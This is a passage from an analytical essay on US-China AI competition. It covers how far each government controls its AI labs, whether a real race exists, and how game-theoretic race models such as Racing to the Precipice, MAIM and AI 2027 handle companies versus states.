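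Officials also get information from companies that want public funding. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In such cases the company, as agent, is helping to choose the goals of the government, its principal, so a policy that looks like state direction may have started with the company.

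### What emergency powers could compel

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the act allows such a use. Its best-established power lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. That could probably get the Pentagon more capacity on a model that a lab already sells. It is much less certain whether that power could make the lab sell on terms it has refused, or retrain a model to do what it was trained to decline.

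A 1948 conscription law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain priority orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote the law for factories, and nobody has tried to use it to seize model weights. A seizure that no law authorized would be hard to defend in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Lin's order cites this case.

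Congress could grant wider powers, and in a grave enough emergency it might do so quickly. Seizing a lab's weights and data centres would give the government the current model. Training a better one would also require the lab's researchers, who could resign. The government didn't face this problem at Hanford during the Second World War, because DuPont was willing to do the work.

### China on the same scale

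Beijing has more ways to influence its companies than Washington does. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the party's charter calls for one wherever at least three party members work. In state-owned enterprises, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the party organisation has a weaker formal role. It is supposed to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, but it has no legal right to decide which models the company trains.

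The Chinese state also owns small stakes with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that another state investor had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. GIC's stake in Anthropic is about as large but comes with no board seat, so the size of a stake doesn't reliably show how much influence it gives. However, the Chinese stakes seem to have been aimed mainly at online news and video, and one director cannot outvote the other two.

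The Chinese government claims something close to command over companies in military and intelligence work. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist national intelligence work. Segal describes how China has spent a decade speeding the transfer of civilian technology such as AI to its armed forces, under a policy called military-civil fusion. But a policy doesn't show how readily companies comply. The military-linked researchers who built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama seem to have used whatever model was convenient.

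If Beijing were directing frontier development, it would probably gather scarce chips in one place. Transformer finds no concerted move to centralise compute, a step it considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt to build AGI by scaling up models. Moonshot's search for chips in Indonesia, Thailand and Europe also suggests that the state is not directing development, since a lab at the centre of a national programme would have less need to rent from outside providers. A secret programme is possible, as China reportedly kept its EUV prototype quiet for years. But a cluster large enough for frontier training would be hard to hide, and its builders would have to take chips from companies that would notice.

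Chinese companies and the state also sometimes want different things. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, while the government's main AI plan does not mention it. Officials want labs to use Chinese chips, but the labs often prefer Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model. The authorities seem to have influenced DeepSeek's choice of chips but not dictated it, since the company could switch back when training on Huawei's chips failed.

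Beijing can be much firmer when it forbids something, as when it reversed the sale of Manus. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech shortly before. As with Anthropic, a company's leader annoyed officials and the company suffered for it. But Anthropic sued the government and won in one of two courts, whereas Ant reorganised its business to satisfy the regulators.

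The Chinese government's control over its AI companies is hard to measure because executives who have seen what happened to Ant may give in before a dispute becomes public. Open refusals could therefore be rare either because executives agree with the government or because they fear it.

### Whether companies are sovereign

Some writers think the whole question of control is backwards, because technology companies are becoming powers in their own right. The political analyst Ian Bremmer made the best-known version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. It runs roughly as follows:

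1. A sovereign makes and enforces the rules within some domain.
2. Large technology companies do this in digital space, where they decide who may speak, sell and connect.
3. Governments cannot effectively reach that space.
4. So the companies exercise a form of sovereignty there.

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts, though no government had told them to. Segal argues that AI labs could also act on their own. They could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and in a dispute over tax or regulation they could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models. Chesterman compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century had its own army.

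The premise that governments have no power over AI companies is weak, at least for frontier AI in powerful states. Labs need grid connections for their data centres and courts to enforce their contracts, and they want protection from spies and foreign rivals. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company's main defence was to turn to American courts. It also had to obey the American export ban of June 2026. The East India Company is a weaker precedent for corporate power than it first seems, because the British state granted its privileges. Parliament ended its rule in India in 1858, and the Crown took over its army.

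Bremmer's argument is stronger for countries without a frontier lab. A small state that runs its public services on an American company's model has little leverage over that company, and banning the model would mostly hurt the state's own citizens.

For the United States, the reply shows only that AI companies are not sovereign, because they depend on the state's courts and power lines. They still do not take orders from the government, which can shut a lab down but may be unable to make it build what the government wants. Segal concludes that whether companies or the state should govern AI remains unsettled, and the conflicting judgments in Anthropic's two cases support that view.

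### Where each government stands

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What a lab trains next | Influence | Mostly influence |
| Whether foreigners may use a model or buy a lab | Veto | Veto |
| On what terms the military may use a model | Bargaining | Command on paper, with little public evidence of practice |
| What refusing the government costs | Lost business, with a chance of winning in court | Possibly the company's future, with little chance in court |

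The American government can block what its AI companies do, but it has to bargain when it wants them to supply something. It could order them to comply only by using emergency powers that nobody has tested on an AI lab. The Chinese government also relies mainly on its power to block, but its companies have more to lose by resisting, so they are under more pressure to grant its requests, and its control comes closer to command. The available evidence does not show either government choosing what its leading labs build.

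A government that can only veto what its AI companies do can still pursue some strategies. It could do much to halt its own labs, or to keep their models from a rival, through prohibitions. It would have more trouble ordering the labs to reach a particular capability first. If American and Chinese labs are nevertheless racing toward the same capabilities, they are probably doing so mainly for their own reasons, with their governments' permission and encouragement.

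## Whether the United States and China want the same prize

American and Chinese labs may be hurrying for their own reasons, but their governments are racing each other only if they want the same thing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a definition from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." A race also seems to require that the competitors share a goal and that whoever reaches it first gets something the others don't.

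Other contests lack at least one of these features. Rivals can obstruct each other while wanting different things. Companies in a market want the same customers, but a late arrival can still do well, as Google did in web search. In an arms build-up, each side adds weapons because the other does, with no set end point. An essay in Lawfare argues that military AI is this last kind of contest.

Speed alone doesn't prove that there is a race. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people can build AI very fast even if speed isn't their best strategy. Whether the two countries are trying to be first is therefore a separate question from whether being first would benefit them.

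### From a Chinese plan to an American one

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in the United States in 2017, after China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article, according to Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The Intercept (2019) objected that nobody had defined what it would mean to beat China.

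The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, gave the idea official backing in 2021. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Cairo Review essay describes how American concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 from misuse of advanced AI in general to misuse by China, and the chip controls of October 2022 followed.

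After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, some Biden officials took up the more specific idea that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance. Axios reported in January 2025 that these officials said every move was calculated to keep China from reaching AGI first.

The Trump administration still described AI development as a race but changed what counted as winning. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The White House wanted to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and have the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. David Sacks, then its AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

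The two goals can justify opposite policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports on a September 2025 event where Anthropic's Dario Amodei said selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to get other American technology "out into the world". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how security experts in Washington attacked the administration for resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China soon after it had promised to win the race.

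Rendall and colleagues treat the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. That is reasonable if the goal is AGI, but selling chips is a way of racing if the goal is a world that runs on American technology.

| Prize | Who has called it the goal | What second place would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting dominance through AGI or superintelligence | Some Biden officials, Amodei | Possibly everything |
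| Worldwide use of one country's chips and models | David Sacks, Nvidia | Sales and influence |
| Higher productivity throughout the economy | China's AI+ initiative | A delay, since both countries can have it |

### Who gains from the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces who promoted the race story in public and which policies they wanted. The article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, gives many examples:

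- In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.
- Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
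- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. But the framing could still be accurate even if it benefits those firms. Aschenbrenner may have invested in chips because he believed his own argument, and Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere.

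A company's commercial interests seem to predict how its leaders define winning the AI race. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that need chips, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to deny them those chips. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

The critics have interests too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The article discloses that the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The authors are criticising a policy that their funder's grants may have helped create, which makes them more credible on that point. But anyone who wants stricter AI regulation would also find it convenient if there were no race.

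Tracing public statements cannot show what Washington would have done without the lobbying. In a discussion published by Brookings, a participant named Edelman said that the race does not motivate most US policy, though people on both sides use it to advance whatever they are working on.

The critics are also not fully independent of each other. Rendall and colleagues, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and *The three main doctrines* all cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. The claim has to be checked against what China has planned and done.

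### What the Chinese government is aiming for

The Chinese government's main AI plan, the AI+ initiative, aims to spread AI through many industries, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. It leaves out AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does include a line about AGI: China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The line doesn't commit the government to any particular method, and it may refer to something more ordinary than what American labs call AGI, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI".

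In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained a great deal from these technologies without inventing them, so this comparison implies much less urgency than comparing AI to nuclear weapons does.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers considered current AI methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching AGI. Some may have changed their minds after the progress of 2026. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar view from a Chinese university expert, who said at a meeting in Tokyo that there was some interest in AGI but that it did not drive Party policy. The remark is weak evidence, because Kulacki does not name the expert, who may have wanted to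 reassure a foreign audience.

The state-owned Bank of China has announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. *The three main doctrines* presents this as a sign that governments are becoming interested in AGI and superintelligence. The investment fits a strategy of spreading AI through industry at least as well. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Chinese factories had about 2 million robots in operation in 2024, more than five times as many as American factories did.

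It is less clear that China leads in using AI generally. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26% in the United States.

The two governments want some of the same things. CSIS expects China's cheap models to win it customers and future revenue in developing economies, and David Sacks wanted those countries to use American technology. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises the idea of a decisive race to AGI but accepts that the competition is real. The competition for customers, though, is mostly commercial. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia can use both Chinese and American models, and neither side loses everything by coming second.

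### Which companies are after AGI

The heads of Chinese companies talk about AGI much more than Chinese officials do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI had become the company's main objective. In September of that year, he named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

Transformer doubts that Chinese companies are investing enough to match such ambitions. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But how much companies spend depends on their resources as well as their goals. According to CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla. Export controls also limit how much Chinese companies can spend on chips.

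Some Chinese scientists also expect a different route to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. So a Chinese lab that spends heavily on robots might be pursuing AGI in a way that a comparison of data centres would miss.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". That fairly described where most of the money was in 2025, but it fits late 2026 less well. Moonshot now trails the American labs closely, and Alibaba has the same stated goal as OpenAI. The leading American labs are still closer to each other than to any Chinese lab, so each probably has more reason to worry about an American competitor. The race is now more accurately described as one between companies, with mostly American leaders and several Chinese companies close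 behind.

### The case for a race between two countries

People who see a two-country race usually base their case on what the winner would gain rather than on China's plans. If AI systems take over AI research, they argue, the leader's advantage could keep growing until no one can catch up. The leader might then build weapons that could disable an opponent's nuclear forces. Each government would have to race to avoid being at the other's mercy, even if it thought the technology unsafe. An essay on deterrence from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this situation the "suicide region".

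This is an argument about incentives, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh's is about what China is doing. Both could be right if there is a prize worth racing for but Beijing has not yet decided to race. Even Aschenbrenner, who made one of the best-known cases for an American sprint, wrote in 2024 of what would happen "If and when the CCP mobilizes". Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from a project with the research organisation RAND, predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer. The Lowy Institute essay goes further, asserting that Beijing already sees the situation this way, but China's published plans do not support that claim.

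The size of the winner's gain is also uncertain. Another Lowy Institute essay argues that if American labs achieved superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Arriving first would then be decisive only if the winner could use its advantage almost immediately. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

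Chinese interest in AGI and superintelligence has probably grown since early 2025. Signs of this include Wu's speech and the line in the Five-Year Plan, which had no equivalent in the earlier AI+ initiative. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite this report as contrary evidence but still conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". On the public record, that seems right about the government but seems to understate Alibaba's interest.

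### How a false description could become true

A false belief can become true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that collapses because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money.

American officials who believe that China is racing to AGI might cut off its supply of chips and relax the rules for American labs. Chinese officials might then infer that Washington expects AGI to be decisive and could use it against them, so they would start a large AGI programme as insurance. The Americans would take this programme as proof that they had been right from the start. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind.

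Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a member of the British team, left Los Alamos, but the project continued. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme. The race against Germany, which had mostly dropped out, thus helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

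A little evidence suggests that the American story already affects debate in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes the process directly. China's effort to make its own chips is weaker evidence, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the 2022 controls, even if they made it more urgent.

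Stronger evidence would be a Chinese plan that sets a date for AGI, a government decision to move scarce chips from many companies to one project, or an order to stop publishing advanced models. If Chinese officials cited American policy when they made such a change, that would suggest American talk of a race had helped to cause it, but if they cited a technical breakthrough, they might have done the same without that talk.

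China's reported travel warnings to AI researchers and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed already point this way, but both have more ordinary explanations. The warnings may be meant to protect trade secrets, and Alibaba may want to earn more from a good model.

American officials' language has changed more visibly. In 2025 Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced its rule on renting chips as a measure to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". The phrase may be mostly branding, but Chinese officials cannot be sure of that.

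## Who the players are in models of an AI race

A formal model of an AI race has to specify who is racing. Some modellers choose companies and others choose states, and the choice can change the advice that follows. A government that thinks its labs cut corners for fear of a foreign rival will try to slow that rival, but this may achieve very little if the labs mostly fear each other.

### Racing to the Precipice

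Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the best-known of these models. It has five rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
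4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that sees another succeed gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and the team that skips the most precautions wins.

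Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. They consider three cases, which differ in what the teams know. The table shows the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
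|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Higher enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

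In one model of competing teams, ignorance about capabilities is always safest, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more mixed result with states as the players. In its model, making every state's capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each state to know only its own, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is a race in which even a small lead makes victory much more likely.

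The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model need not be countries. They suggest merging groups as well as building trust "between nations and groups". They give every team the same enmity, though they mention in a footnote that it could vary.

Later modellers have turned the teams into countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build on the model with two states as players. They justify having only two by the "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent" that superintelligence requires. This is a good reason to have few players, but not to make them states, because the computing power and talent are in a handful of companies, several of them in the same country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, lists as a limitation that private actors and smaller states may be racing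 too.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

The case in which every team knows all the capabilities has a simple solution for two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the follower has to make up the difference by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be just below *s* − *D*. It compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *D*.
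- If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower benefits from overtaking if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *D*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. Since safety can't exceed 1, the limit is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the gap between the top two teams, which they call Δ.

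The enmity in this formula is the follower's enmity toward the leader, so a leader that bears no ill will to anyone still has to cut corners on safety if its closest rival would rather risk a disaster than see it win.

### Adding a rival at home

In the original model, all teams have the same enmity, so the second-placed team always sets the limit. If enmities differ, a team further back might set it instead. The following extension is only an illustration with invented numbers.

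Suppose an American lab leads a foreign rival by 0.3 and a domestic rival by 0.05. The foreign rival would hate to see the lab win (*e* = 0.9), and the domestic rival would mind much less (*e* = 0.25). In a Nash equilibrium each team considers only changes to its own plan, so one can calculate the limit for each rival separately. The leader has to stay within the lower limit.

| | Limit set by the foreign rival | Limit set by the domestic rival | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
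|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Foreign rival slowed until *D* = 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Domestic rivalry ended | 0.33 | None | 0.33 | 67% |
| Both | 0.67 | None | 0.67 | 33% |

Slowing the foreign rival has no effect at first, because competition with the domestic rival keeps the leader's safety level at 0.20. At that level, the foreign rival couldn't win even if it dropped all its precautions. Slowing it helps only after the domestic rivalry ends, which raises the leader's safety level to 0.33.

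A two-country model of the same situation would leave out the domestic rival. In that model, the leader's safety would start at 0.33, and slowing the foreign rival would double it.

The result depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If the domestic rival's enmity were below 0.15, or the leader were more than about 0.08 ahead of that rival, the foreign rival would set the limit and the two-country model would be right. Judging by public test scores, the leading American labs seem closer to each other than to any Chinese lab, but nobody has measured enmity. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses might have an enmity toward a domestic rival far above 0.25, while a company whose staff expect to share in the benefits of the rival's victory might have almost none.

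The illustration also assumes that all players know each other's capabilities and choose a safety level only once. It leaves out the possibility that slowing a foreign rival makes that rival more hostile.

It also leaves out spillovers between competitors. If half of every improvement the leader makes reaches the foreign rival, for example through distillation, then an improvement of 0.2 increases the leader's lead from 0.3 to only 0.4, and the limit set by the foreign rival rises to 0.44 instead of 0.56. If a domestic rival learns everything by hiring the leader's researchers, the lead over that rival stays at 0.05 however fast the leader works, so going faster gives the leader no extra room for safety.

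### Races between companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs, with no foreign country involved. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use to make models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

In Gan's model, each lab slows down only if the reduction in danger is worth the delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, on a scale where 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 is due to the lab wanting its reward sooner, 0.005 to the lab counting only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, and 0.075 to the competition for the lead. If one rule bound all three labs, none could gain on the others by hurrying,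 and together they would accept a month's delay for a cut of just 0.0025.

The racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the labs take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

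Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model shows that competition between domestic companies could explain such a pace without competition from China, which counts against the premise that relations between states decide the outcome. It can't show that real labs are racing this hard, because Gan chose the inputs that set the pace.

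Gan finds that spillovers can also make a race safer. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. A foreign lab that used them and kept its own research secret could get ahead and restart the race.

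*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as safety research progresses. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for the threshold to catch up. In between, both racing and waiting are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

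Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that breaks an understanding can gain a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that ignorance is safest, probably because the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other.

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But they assume that both firms earn more when both advance equally. That is probably true of two companies in a growing market, but two governments that care mainly about their relative military strength may see no gain in advancing equally.

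### Races between states

Advocates of a national race to AGI usually seem to have a simpler game in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it in order to criticise it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the players could equally be two companies in the same country.

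Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, and that the payoffs leave out much of the danger. Roussel and colleagues put the danger into their model. Each state either pauses work on superintelligence or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. What the states do depends mostly on how bad they think losing control would be:

- If they think it bad enough, both pause.
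- If they fear a rival's victory more, both race.
- In some cases both would prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other to keep it.
- In others the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

This model still works fairly well when companies are added. A government pauses simply by forbidding its labs to do something and races by allowing it, and both Washington and Beijing have shown that they can impose such bans. The model is weaker in how it measures the gap between the two states. It combines compute, research and GDP, but no lab can draw on its country's whole total. The model also leaves out third countries. A lab under a moratorium might rent chips abroad, and some of its researchers might leave for a country that had not paused.

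*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners to win, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it.

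*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in people. Participants were told that they represented companies. They played in pairs for at least five rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each, and the player with the most progress at the end won.

The laggard most tempted to gamble might be an American lab two months behind another American lab, which a model of two states leaves out. Shared suppliers would change the model too. If Washington cuts off chips to a Chinese competitor that is already behind, the competitor may fall so far back that it gives up. But if it was level with the leader, the same policy could leave it just far enough behind to start gambling. Leaks and researchers who change sides close the gap without either government deciding to. Whether a smaller gap makes the race safer depends on how hostile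 the two sides are.

A leader might also share knowledge on purpose. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. If the prize for leading is large, the bargain works only when the gap between them is moderate. A government that owned the research could make such an offer. The US government owned the patents from Hanford, but it doesn't own OpenAI's or Anthropic's discoveries, so it would first have to buy them or compel the companies to share them.

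### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare relations between AI powers to nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without expecting to be destroyed in return. Hendrycks and colleagues call their equivalent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja restate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

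1. A large enough lead in AI could give one state a permanent advantage over the others.
2. No superpower would let a rival get that far without responding.
3. Capable states can sabotage each other's AI projects, and would threaten to do so.
4. With the right stabilising measures, these threats would stop any state from making a bid for dominance.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would respond in time or sabotage a rival effectively. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop work that looks harmless. They add that a government might still risk an attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

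States are more plausible players here than in most models, because companies don't threaten each other with missiles. A threatened government could also comply by forbidding the work. But it would need to know which of its labs had passed the limit, and the US government relies partly on the labs to tell it what they have built.

MAIM also does little to restrain rivalry between labs in the same country. Chinese threats of sabotage might keep American labs from crossing some threshold, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still race each other up to it. A lab can't lawfully threaten to sabotage a domestic competitor, so no similar deterrent restrains that race.

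A state's AI project is harder to threaten when its data centres, staff and model weights are spread across several countries. An attack on OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi would also be an attack on the United Arab Emirates, and destroying one data centre would not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Foreign staff could make a project easier for rivals to monitor, which should stabilise deterrence, but they could also make it easier to sabotage in secret. The United States can also use a less violent measure against China, which is to withhold chips. China has no equally direct way to slow American labs, so the deterrence is not fully mutual.

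### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. At the start, its central company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against American competitors three to nine months behind it. The only Chinese AI company in the story is DeepCent. According to a footnote, it stands in for several Chinese companies with strong AGI projects, to avoid singling one out.

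The story gradually becomes mostly a contest between two national projects. In mid-2026 the Chinese government gathers the country's researchers and much of its compute around DeepCent. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's best models. In one of the two endings, the White House uses the Defense Production Act to take computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors and give it to OpenBrain.

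*AI 2027* therefore includes companies, leaks and a supply of chips that one side can restrict. But because it represents China's AI companies as a single company, DeepCent, it leaves out the competition between Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot for staff, chips and customers. The American competitors also matter less as the scenario goes on, although in the worked example above a close domestic rival affected the leader's safety more than the foreign one did.

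The Chinese merger is one of the easier predictions to check. There was no public sign of it by December 2026, which is weak evidence against the rest of the story. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as something so detailed could be. A story like that can get many details wrong and still be right that governments will take over.

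### What players did in simulation games

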